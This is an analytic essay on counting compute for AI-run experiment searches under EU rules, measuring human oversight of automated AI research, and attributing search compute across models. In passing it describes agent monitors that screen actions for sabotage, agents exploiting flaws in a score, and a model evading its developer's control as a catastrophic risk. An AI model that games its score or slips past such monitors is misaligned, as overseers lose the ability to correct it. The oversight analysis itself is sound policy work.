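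Whether failed trials are exempt depends largely on what counts as one experiment. Paragraph 122 exempts failed experiments in generating synthetic data, while paragraph 120 counts the rejected samples from a successful one. A developer could describe 100 trials as one successful search, which would make the 99 rejected trials resemble rejected samples, or as 100 separate experiments, 99 of which failed. The exemption for failed data experiments is an example of the exemption for lessons learnt by humans, so the second description helps the developer only if humans learnt the lessons. In an AI-run search, neither description clearly leads to an exemption.

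The guidelines also exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, since a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. If they treated trials the same way, a developer could exempt its search by publishing the results. That would be odd for a rule about capabilities, because publishing the results doesn't make the developer's model weaker. The exemption might still be good policy, because other developers would not have to repeat the work.

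Erben and colleagues would reject the example itself, because they argue against counting the compute for reusable synthetic data at all. Their reason is that two equally useful training examples can have very different amounts of compute behind them, since a developer might generate 10 answers and keep the best, or generate 100 and keep the top 1%. The consultation draft took a more practical approach and let providers use reasonable estimates when they did not know how many samples had been rejected. Developers of AI-run searches have less need for estimates, since their systems usually log every trial.

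### Five ways to adopt a change

Suppose a model's final run takes 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer first runs 1,000 trials of 10^21 FLOP each, or 10^24 FLOP in total. Counting the trials raises the model's total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it above the EU threshold of 10^25. The table applies the literal reading of the exemption and leaves out the proposing system's inference, which would be small here.

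| How the change reaches the recipe | Does the exemption apply? | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A human reads the results and writes the change | Yes | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| A human picks from AI proposals | Only to trials that the AI did not use | 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 |
| A human approves the change without reading the results | No | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| The AI adopts the change itself | No | 1.05 × 10^25 |
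| The developer trains the AI's own weights on the outcomes | No | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The provider probably cannot omit the trials on the grounds that they are only about 10% of the total and the guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. That margin applies to the provider's best judgement of a quantity that is hard to measure, so it should not cover a provider that knows exactly what its trials used and decides to omit them. The provider also has to document its assumptions, which would include the assumption that the trials are exempt.

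The exemption describes a case in which a human engineer reads the results and writes the change. It should still apply if the engineer reads an AI's summary instead of the raw numbers, or asks an AI to write the code, as long as the engineer understands the result and decides what to do about it.

**A human picks from AI proposals.** Which trials count depends on how the AI arrived at its proposals. If it suggested five changes before seeing any results, and an engineer compared the trials of all five, then only the engineer learnt from those trials. More often, an agent uses earlier results to improve its later proposals. Suppose it uses the first 900 trials to produce a shortlist and the engineer uses the last 100 to choose from it. On the literal reading, only the first 900 trials count, for a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would be above the threshold even though a person made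 an informed final decision.

A human who approves a change without reading it has learnt only that the system recommends it. The developer can say that a person authorised every change, but the exemption is about learning. The approval may still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding who is responsible for the change.

**The AI adopts the change itself.** Ning and colleagues' searches worked like this, and so did the keep-or-discard step in Karpathy's project.

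The two questions that Erben and colleagues propose give a different result for such searches. If the 1,000 trials use separate small models to find a good recipe, they neither update the final model's parameters nor depend on its current state. Erben and colleagues therefore leave them out, whether a person or an AI read the results.

Now suppose that the AI runs its tests during the final run. At ten points, it makes five copies of the current model, trains each with different settings for 0.25% of the run, and continues from the best. It discards the other four each time, and the 40 discarded copies together use compute equal to 10% of the final run's, or 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding this compute brings the total to 1.045 × 10^25 FLOP, again above the threshold.

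These tests depend on the model's current state, because the best settings halfway through a run may be wrong for any other model, but it is less clear that a setting is a training input. The study gives examples of inputs such as data and labels, and it generally recommends ignoring discarded branches. However, it counts active learning, so the case for counting all 50 copies would be much stronger if the AI were choosing data instead of a learning rate. Under the study as written, a developer could probably leave out the discarded copies, but it would have to rely on the explicit exclusion of discarded branches, not on the test for training inputs.

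If the developer trains the AI's own weights on trial outcomes, and that AI is also the model it releases, the weight updates count even under the Commission's narrow definition of training compute. The exemption for human lessons does not apply, because the trials improve the model through its weights.

Counting only these updates would leave out almost all of the compute. Suppose each trial produces a record of 20,000 tokens, and the developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on it once. That update takes 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, while the trial itself took 10^21, or about 80,000 times as much. AlphaGo Zero also used more compute to search for moves than to learn from them, though the gap was much smaller, and Erben and colleagues counted the search.

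Whether the study's method would count these trials depends on how the developer uses them. If the model proposes each experiment based on what it can currently do, the outcomes are most useful for correcting that model's mistakes, and the trials probably count. If the developer stores 1,000 outcomes that could train any research agent equally well, those outcomes are closer to an ordinary dataset, and the method would exclude the compute used to create them. A real project might start with stored outcomes and add new ones from the current model, so the developer would have to split the trials between the two groups.

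Whether the lessons are exempt could make a large difference. In the present example, the trials are enough to take the model over the threshold. By contrast, the study applies its test to preference training for Tülu 405B, an open language model, where it hardly mattered which parts of the stage counted because the whole stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training.

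The Commission also exempts the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, even when the auxiliary model and the released model are the same. This exemption doesn't seem to cover the small trial models. A developer might call them auxiliary because they help to produce the reward, but they are the work being scored, whereas a reward model scores the work of another model.

If the AI is a separate proposing system, its own training is probably exempt as auxiliary, but the trials still affect the released model through an AI, as they do when the AI adopts a change itself. Erben and colleagues would count more compute if the two systems improve each other during training. They discuss generative adversarial networks, in which one model learns to produce convincing images and another learns to detect them. They count the training and inference of both models because each depends on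 the other's current state. A proposing system comes close to this if it keeps learning from the released model's weaknesses and changing that model's training in response.

### Objections to counting AI-run trials

On the literal reading, identical experiments can count differently depending on whether a person or an AI agent reads the results. Two developers could run the same 1,000 trials, arrive at the same recipe and train identical models, but have an engineer read the results at the first and an agent read them at the second. Only the second developer's model would cross the threshold, although the two models are equally capable and equally dangerous.

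The Commission has given no reason for treating human and AI lessons differently. EU guidance does already treat identical models differently in another case, since the compute used to generate synthetic data counts only if the data is private, even when the same samples are available publicly. But that distinction has a practical reason, which is that nobody can reliably identify synthetic data in a public collection.

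A possible reason is scale. If an engineer needs ten minutes to understand one trial, 1,000 trials take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. An agent has no such limit, so AI-run searches could grow far beyond what people could follow. That would justify paying attention to very large searches, but it would make more sense to count them by their size than by who reads the results. This objection suggests that the literal reading is bad policy, although it does not show that the reading is wrong.

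The compute used in discarded trials may also be a poor guide to a model's capability. Adding it to the compute of the final run assumes that an operation in a failed trial is as good an indicator of capability as an operation in the model's training. This is hardly plausible for a search like Ning and colleagues' largest one, where the later submissions added very little.

A good argument for counting trials is that leaving them out hides a real source of improvement. A separate figure for the search would show that source without treating all operations as equal. A weaker argument is that the present total already mixes operations of very unequal value. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute went into post-training, which improved its reasoning far more than that share would suggest. The total is already rough, but that doesn't justify making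 it rougher by adding trials.

Counting trials could also discourage safety research. A developer just below the threshold might cancel experiments on making its model refuse dangerous requests, because each one would bring it closer to additional duties. Erben and colleagues describe a similar effect for model merging, where the compute of several models adds up but capabilities improve much less.

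The effect should be limited to developers near the threshold. A developer whose model is already at 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes on no new duties by running more trials. Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) remain exempt if they are purely diagnostic. Recital 111 refers to activities intended to enhance capabilities, so a trial that aims only to reduce harmful behaviour may not count. The Commission's general rule is less favourable to such trials because it depends on what the compute contributed, not on what the developer intended.

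An explicit exemption for safety trials would be difficult to apply. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques, because they often improve capabilities too and are hard to separate from capability techniques. For example, a search for a training recipe that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as both safety and capabilities work. Separating the two would be even harder if an AI ran the search, since one agent may test hundreds of changes against a score that combines safety and performance.

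A developer could also regain the exemption by having a person approve the changes that succeed. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 changes succeed and a manager spends one minute approving each. Those 20 minutes would remove 10^24 FLOP from the developer's total without changing the search or the model.

On the literal reading, this should not work. A manager can sign off on changes without learning from them, and even if the manager studied all 20, the agent would still have used the other results along the way. But the developer has an incentive to overstate the manager's role, and a regulator would struggle to disprove its account because the developer holds most of the evidence about what its staff read and understood.

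The incentive is partly good. If the exemption requires real understanding, developers have a reason to keep people involved who can explain why a change works. That might matter more than an accurate compute total, though nothing in the guidelines suggests that the Commission had this in mind.

The Commission could remove the loophole by deleting "by humans" from the exemption. Trials that contribute only lessons would then be exempt with or without a signature, but an AI-run search of any size would add nothing to the total. The Commission could instead count every trial that helped to select the recipe, whether a person or an AI made the selection. Signatures would again make no difference, but the total would include a great deal of ordinary research. If the Commission keeps the present wording, the exemption will depend on whether a person learnt from the trials, so it will need a way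 to distinguish reviewers who understood the results from those who only signed.

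## Measuring human oversight of the loop

A signature records that a person approved a change, but not how much they understood or how much training an AI system could start before anyone had another chance to stop it. Developers can measure part of this from their compute logs, and the results are useful whether or not human approval exempts any compute under the EU guidelines.

### Four powers over a search

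People can control a search by setting its goal and scoring method, approving individual trials, approving large runs, or deciding whether to adopt the result. A developer can keep some of these powers and hand the rest to an AI system, so "human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements.

Whoever sets the goal and the score influences every trial without reading any of them. Karpathy kept this influence by writing the agent's instructions and putting the preparation file off limits. But control over the score helps only to the extent that the score measures what people want. In the safety project where Claude agents designed every experiment, the task was to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and the score was the share of a performance gap that the method recovered. Two researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative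 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had full control of the score, but Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Approving each trial gives people the closest control but is the hardest to sustain. One person could follow Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, which ran about two trials a day for ten weeks, but not an agent that runs 12 an hour through the night. Large runs are few, so people can approve each one. The decision to adopt the result is the last chance to reject a change, but by then the search has used its compute, and the reviewer often sees only the winning change and the system's explanation of why it won.

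According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company still choose what to research, select which ideas and findings to follow up, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or deploying a system. These decisions cover the goal, large runs and adoption. It is less clear who approves single trials. A researcher who judges which ideas to pursue might approve each experiment, or might choose a direction and leave the experiments to an agent.

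### Candidate measures

The table proposes four measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions per trial | Human decisions ÷ trials | Gives a tiny trial the same weight as a full-size run |
| Compute committed between decisions | Compute the system may use before it needs another human decision | An average hides the largest commitments |
| Share of proposals overruled | Proposals that people reject or change ÷ proposals they review | Falls when proposals improve, and also when reviewers stop looking |
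| Review time per decision | Time spent on review ÷ decisions | An open window is not the same as attention |

A decision should count as human oversight only if a person could have refused and the system would then have stopped. A summary that arrives each morning while the next trials are already running should not count, because it only informs people.

Suppose the developer in the earlier ledger had people review the 4,000 small trials in twelve batches and paused the search during each review. The reviewers also approved every mid-size trial, every retraining round and both full-size runs.

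| Stage | Human decisions | FLOP released by each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 12 | 4 × 10^22 |
| Mid-size trials | 40 | 7.75 × 10^21 |
| Abandoned run | 1 | 2.34 × 10^24 |
| Final run | 1 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Retraining rounds | 3 | 3 × 10^23 |

People reviewed small trials in batches of about 333 but approved mid-size trials one at a time. A mid-size trial uses 65 times as much compute as a small one, so each mid-size approval released about a fifth as much compute as each batch review. By this measure, people oversaw the mid-size stage more closely.

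The approval for the abandoned run committed 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of the whole planned run, but the run had used 2.34 × 10^24 when it stopped. Even that smaller amount is nearly three times the compute of all 4,040 trials together. If an engineer noticed a fault and stopped the run, a second human decision limited the loss, but if the hardware failed, there was no such decision. An oversight record should therefore give both the compute that each approval committed and the compute used before the next human decision.

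### Why counting approvals misleads

The developer made 57 decisions, of which 52 (91%) concerned trials that together used less than 7% of the compute. The other five released the remaining 93%. The median decision released 7.75 × 10^21 FLOP, and the largest released about 1,000 times as much. The mean, about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, doesn't describe any of the stages well. Someone who wants to know how much compute the system can use without another human decision needs the largest figure or, better, the full list.

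Whether more approvals reduce that figure depends on where they are added. If the developer required a new decision at every tenth of a full-size run, the final run would take ten approvals instead of one, and the abandoned run would take three. These eleven extra decisions would cut the largest commitment to 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what it was. Approving each of the 4,000 small trials separately would leave the largest commitment unchanged.

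It could also make the review of small trials worse. If a person spends ten seconds clicking "approve" on each one, human time for the whole stage would be about 11 hours, compared with 24 hours for twelve two-hour reviews. Yet decisions would rise from about one per 78 trials to one per trial, and the compute between decisions in this stage would fall by a factor of more than 300. In a two-hour review, someone can compare results and notice that the agent has started to exploit a flaw in the score, which nobody will notice in ten seconds.

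Review time can show when reviewers are clicking "approve" without careful review, but it is easy to inflate, so it helps to know what reviewers did with the time. The share of proposals they overruled seems to indicate this, although small samples make it imprecise. If reviewers overruled two of the 40 mid-size proposals, the observed share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 17%. If they overruled nothing in the twelve batch reviews, the underlying rate could still be as high as about 22%.

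A falling share is also ambiguous, as Anthropic's data illustrate. *When AI builds itself* reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful if a Claude model judges that Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. The trend probably does reflect better work, but if engineers checked less carefully, they would also make fewer corrections, and the success rate could rise. Anthropic warns only that changes in workload can shift the rate in the short term.

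A high share of overruled proposals is not necessarily good either, since the reviewer may be wrong. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64% of cases. This shows that some human interventions make research worse, but not that the model has better judgement in general, because the company chose moments where the human decision had room for improvement. A target for overruling proposals would encourage more such interventions.

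A better test of reviewers would be to plant bad proposals among the real ones. If a developer inserts 20 changes with known faults and a reviewer rejects 16, the catch rate is 80%, while a reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate of zero. The developer can stop any approved planted changes from running, so the test needs almost no compute. The planted faults must be about as hard to spot as real ones, and they will be harder to write as the AI system's proposals become harder for people to understand.

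### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Its prototype R&D Automation Index measures AI's share of research on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Most of the work now falls between AL3 and AL4, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

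Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. Anthropic built the index behind these figures from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

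The definition matters more here than any bias the rating method may introduce. "A human supervises" could describe someone who approves every large run or someone who reads a summary at the end, so two teams could both be at AL4 with very different numbers in the ledger. The 26% also measures work rather than compute, so the AI-led part might account for a small fraction of the experiments or for most of them. Anthropic can apparently track compute for AI-driven research separately, because it reports that safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research in a sample week in July and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. It could presumably publish the AI-driven share of compute as well.

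Anthropic measures its oversight of agents by coverage, latency and escalation rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Coverage is complete on its most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents work at any one time. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review. People receive about 50 of the highest-priority cases.

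So a person sees roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. The system flags one or two in every thousand it reads, so a person sees one in every one to two million transcripts overall. This is a sensible way to look for sabotage or dangerous actions in a huge volume of work, and few companies publish anything comparable. But these figures count each action, such as running a command, as an agent decision. The monitor may correctly allow an agent to start a training run even if nobody asked whether the run was worth starting. A monitor could therefore check every action while humans make no decisions about training.

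OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition assumes human direction, so we can infer little from the claim about how much direction people gave. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, and that agents rarely did high-level planning.

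The same report gives 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. If an agent-workday is also eight hours, researchers who did nothing but review would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, so each researcher has more trials to follow. OpenAI links the record to greater use of its coding agent and to more available compute, so agents may not be the main cause.

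OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that by October agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, up from 13% in March. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. If a company hands over monitoring first, a person may still approve every launch while no person checks the run until it ends. The number of approvals would stay the same, but the compute used between human decisions would grow.

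### When code outruns its reviewers

The best evidence that review is becoming scarce comes from software. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this overstates the gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint there, and compares this to Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and everything else becomes instant, the project can go at most five times faster unless review is shortened too.

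Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer read each proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. That makes it useful as an extra check, but it would have missed the other two thirds, so the result is a poor reason to remove human review.

None of this shows how people make decisions about training. The length of a change has almost no relation to the compute it commits. Editing one number can start a 10^24 FLOP run, while thousands of new lines may only tidy up a dashboard. A company can also have a queue of unread code and still hold a proper meeting before each large run. Unread code and poorly reviewed training runs could well occur together, because the same researchers often review both, but only records of training approvals could show whether they do.

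### Legal duties on internal use

A proposing system may be used only inside the company that built it, and California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Reports of critical safety incidents must state whether internal use was involved.

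These duties are narrow. They concern catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through specific kinds of event. These include a model evading its developer's control, and a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. A search in which nobody reviewed any trials would not count as a catastrophic risk for that reason alone, and the summaries don't have to include any of the four measures.

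The duty also depends on the system that proposes the changes, not the resulting model. The model in the ledger is far below 10^26 FLOP, but if its developer used its own frontier model to run the search, the internal-use duties would apply to that frontier model. If the developer rented the proposing system from another company, the most natural reading is that the developer does not have to provide a summary, since the duty concerns a developer's own frontier models. No authority appears to have ruled on the point. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's models in this way to design architectures.

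Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use is an open question. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four ways it might. The clearest is Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to providers that put an AI system into service. Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The other three rely on placing a system on the market, using it as a deployer in the Union, and using its output there.

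A research agent most clearly comes under the EU AI Act when a company puts it into service. That route applies to AI systems, whereas general-purpose models, which are the ones with compute thresholds, come under the Act when a provider places them on the market. A company could therefore put an agent into service without bringing the model inside it under the compute rules. The agent also has to be used in the Union, and it is doubtful that a search run by staff in California on American computers meets that condition.

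The main objection rests on the exception in Article 2(6) for scientific research and development. Pistillo concludes that internal use falls under the Act unless a company developed and deployed the system solely for scientific research. On that view, a commercial coding model that also runs experiments would not be exempt. An agent built only for research might be exempt, depending on whether improving a company's next product counts as scientific research. This is one serious interpretation of a disputed text, but Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and the memorandum had not yet gone through review.

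The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering the loop. Its signatories agree to describe how a model has contributed to the development, oversight or evaluation of other models, and how they plan to use AI to develop that model further over the next six months. They must also treat the capability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. A signatory could meet these commitments in a few paragraphs without reporting how many decisions humans made.

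### One report or two

The strongest reason to include oversight in the compute report is that the most informative measure of oversight needs both approval records and compute data. Without the compute data, the twelve reviews and the approval of the final run look like thirteen similar events. The training log already records the compute each job used, so adding the approver's name and the time they spent would take little work. If separate teams wrote separate reports, they might define a trial or a run differently, and readers could not then match approvals to compute.

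Compute is much easier to check than human attention, which is among the hardest inputs to verify. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A FLOP total should not depend on how carefully people supervised the work, but if one report covered both compute and attention, companies and regulators might start to treat approvals as a reason to count less compute. That would strengthen the existing incentive to collect signatures.

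A developer may need to report only once that a model will pass a compute threshold, but human oversight can change quickly. Claude's share of leading work at Anthropic went from under 1% to 26% in six months, so an oversight figure from the start of that period would have been badly out of date by the end. Quarterly reports, like the default under SB 53, suit oversight figures better than a single notice.

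Confidentiality is another reason to report compute totals separately from oversight records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to judge how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A full record of which proposals people overruled, and why, would raise the same concern because it would in effect describe the training recipe. A total in FLOP reveals much less, and a company should not be able to withhold it because it is reported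 alongside confidential information.

Two separate reports with one shared table seem best. The compute report would give total compute, unadjusted for oversight, and list each large run with the compute that its approval committed. The oversight report would come out quarterly, use the same run identifiers, and add review times, overruled proposals and the results of tests with planted faults. Its categories of work could come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a proposed list of research tasks named after the American database of occupations. One of the listed examples, "deciding what experiment to run next", is much closer to a training decision than a share of merged code is.

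Most disclosure of this information is currently voluntary. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. A legal duty to report oversight would also need its own trigger, because a duty that applied only to models above a compute threshold could miss developers whose automated searches work so well that their final runs stay below it.

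## Shared searches, repeated retraining and whole-developer counts

Developers often use one search for several models, and they may retrain the same model many times. Whoever counts the compute then has to decide how much of each search, and how much earlier training, to attribute to each model. Regulators could avoid this problem by counting all the compute a developer uses for research, but that total is less informative about any one model.

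### Dividing one search among several models

Suppose an AI-run search takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer uses the resulting recipe for three models, releasing the small one first. The table gives each model's total under four rules, in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10. The example assumes that search compute counts toward a model's total, which is unsettled in the EU.

| Rule | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Sum |
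|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only, for comparison | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Whole search to each model | 3 | 8 | 11 | 22 |
| Equal shares | 1.67 | 6.67 | 9.67 | 18 |
| Shares by final-run size | 1.13 | 6.75 | 10.13 | 18 |
| Whole search to the first model | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |

The large model passes the threshold under two of the four rules, although the developer did the same work in every case.

Equal shares are easy to manipulate. If the developer trains a fourth model with only 10^22 FLOP, each model's share of the search falls from 0.67 × 10^24 to 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing the search in proportion to final-run size prevents this, because a tiny model gets a tiny share. But the developer could still bring the large model below the threshold by training a fourth model of the same size, which would reduce the large model's share to 0.72 × 10^24 FLOP and its total to 9.72 × 10^24 FLOP.

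Both kinds of share also depend on models that don't exist yet. An EU provider estimating its compute before pre-training may not know how many later models will use the recipe. If the large model came first, it would be assigned all of the search compute and exceed the threshold. Under equal shares, it would then drop below the threshold once the other two models also used the recipe.

Assigning the whole search to the first model gives totals that never change afterwards. In the example, though, that model is far too small to matter, and a developer could release a small model first so that the search is counted there.

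For a threshold, the best of the four rules is to assign the search's full compute to each model, because each model benefits from the full recipe. If the reports give each search its own identifier, anyone adding up compute across models can count each search once.

The Commission's guidelines contain no rule for dividing a search's compute among models, and their general rule does not discount compute that also helped another model. The most natural reading is that any search compute that counts at all counts in full for each model it helped, but no authority appears to have ruled on this.

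The Olmo 3 project shows why this rule needs a limit. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the GPU time that went into Olmo 3, which comes in two sizes, each with a Think and an Instruct variant. Only the Think variant writes out long reasoning before it answers. At each size, both variants start from the same base model.

| Model | GPU-hours for the shared base | GPU-hours for its own later training | Total |
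|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 246,513 | 4,169 | 250,682 |
| 7B Think | 246,513 | 10,046 | 256,559 |
| 32B Instruct | 1,120,912 | 7,128 | 1,128,040 |
| 32B Think | 1,120,912 | 96,561 | 1,217,473 |

The four totals add up to 2.85 million GPU-hours, almost twice the 1.49 million that the final runs used, because each base appears twice.

The project used another 6.85 million GPU-hours for development, which includes tuning, failed runs and experiments with data. Dividing these hours equally would add 1.71 million to each model, while dividing them by model size would add 0.60 million to 7B Instruct and 2.92 million to 32B Think. Adding all the development hours to each model would bring 7B Instruct to 7.1 million, 28 times the hours used for its own training. At the peak speed that the Commission's guidelines use for this chip, and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that is about 7.6 × 10^24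 FLOP, or three quarters of the EU threshold.

Some of that development, such as experiments on how to train the larger model to reason, probably did nothing for 7B Instruct. A sensible limit is to assign each model the full compute of the trials whose results it uses, and none of the rest. This requires a record of which trials led to which settings. Morrison and colleagues report development compute by training stage, not by model, so outsiders can't apply the limit to Olmo 3.

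### A chain of three generations

Retraining raises a similar question, because a model may inherit both weights and recipes from its predecessors. Suppose a developer produces three generations of a model, and each generation uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP for search. The totals below are again in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| What counts | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
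|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh weights, training only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fresh weights, training and the model's own search | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Carried-over weights, all training | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Carried-over weights, all training and all searches | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The third model's total can therefore be 3 × 10^24, 5 × 10^24, 9 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and only the last exceeds the EU threshold. With all searches included, the second generation totals exactly 10^25, which does not trigger the presumption because it applies only above that figure. Without the searches, a chain with carried-over weights would first exceed the threshold in the fourth generation, at 1.2 × 10^25.

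Paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines counts the training behind carried-over weights, so the third generation has at least 9 × 10^24 FLOP if it keeps the earlier weights. The searches would raise this to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP unless the exemption for lessons learnt by humans covers them.

A third model with new weights may still use what all three searches found. Counting those searches in full gives (3 + 6) × 10^24 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is the same total as for carried-over weights without any searches, although the two models have very different histories. A report should therefore list inherited training and inherited searches separately.

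Paragraph 121 also gives developers a reason to pass on a model's knowledge without its weights. Suppose each generation has 50 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The second generation writes one trillion tokens of private training data for a third model with fresh weights. Writing the data takes about 10^23 FLOP, so the third model's total is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the 9 × 10^24 used to train all three generations. The earlier training seems not to count because the guidelines exempt the training of a parent model used in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs.

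Branches can lead to double counting. If two teams each use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to retrain a second-generation model whose total is already 6 × 10^24, each branch has a total of 9 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared 6 × 10^24 only once, so a model made by averaging the two branches' weights has a total of 12 × 10^24 rather than 18 × 10^24.

Erben and colleagues treat some other combinations more leniently. If a developer builds a larger model from ten finished models of 10^25 FLOP each, their rule would count only the largest of the ten, plus any new training. The wording of paragraph 121 suggests counting all ten, which total 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they know of no evidence that anyone does this.

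Developers can also retrain a model by freezing its original weights and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter. This cuts the FLOP by only about a third, because each frozen parameter still takes about four operations per token, compared with six in full training. Many such updates can therefore use a lot of compute in total, even if each one changes very few weights.

### Trial updates in SEAL

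*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model proposes its own retraining. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of statements that follow from the passage. A program then trains an adapter on the self-edit and asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text. The self-edit's score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

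The researchers used these scores to teach the model to write better self-edits. They ran two rounds with 50 passages each. For every passage, the model wrote five self-edits, and the researchers tested each one with three random seeds:

50 passages × 5 self-edits × 3 seeds = 750 trial updates per round

The researchers averaged each self-edit's scores across the three seeds, kept the best self-edit for each passage, and trained the model on those 50. Each self-edit they kept therefore required 15 trial updates, which comes to 750 per round and 1,500 for the finished model. Each round had only 250 scored candidates, because each candidate's score was the average of three trials.

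The researchers kept none of the weights from the 750 trial updates. Only the last step, which trained on the 50 chosen self-edits for two passes, changed the model itself. If each trial went through its self-edit ten times, as in the paper's single-passage tests, the trials made 150 passes for every self-edit kept, compared with two in the final training. Counting only updates to the weights that were kept would miss almost all of the compute. At the reported 30 to 45 seconds per evaluation, 750 trials run in sequence would take about six to nine hours.

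Erben and colleagues' test would probably include the trials on its second ground, because they produce training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Zweiger and colleagues collect new scores in each round because a self-edit's score depends on the model's weights at that moment and can become outdated when the weights change. The Commission's rule for private synthetic data would also cover the writing of all the self-edits, but it doesn't mention the training runs that score them.

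The trials improved the model, which answered 47.0% of questions correctly after SEAL's two rounds, compared with 39.7% when it trained on self-edits it had written without this practice. But a series of self-edits to the same weights gradually made the model worse at questions about earlier passages. A model that retrains itself often may therefore keep adding compute without keeping all the skills it gained. Its cumulative total would then be a weaker sign of capability than the same compute used in one well-planned run. SEAL is a small research system, with 7 billion parameters in this experiment, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

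### How much compute lies outside final runs

A whole-developer count would include all the compute a company uses for research and training over a period such as a year. It would not need rules for dividing that compute among individual models. The total would be much larger than the compute used for the final runs alone.

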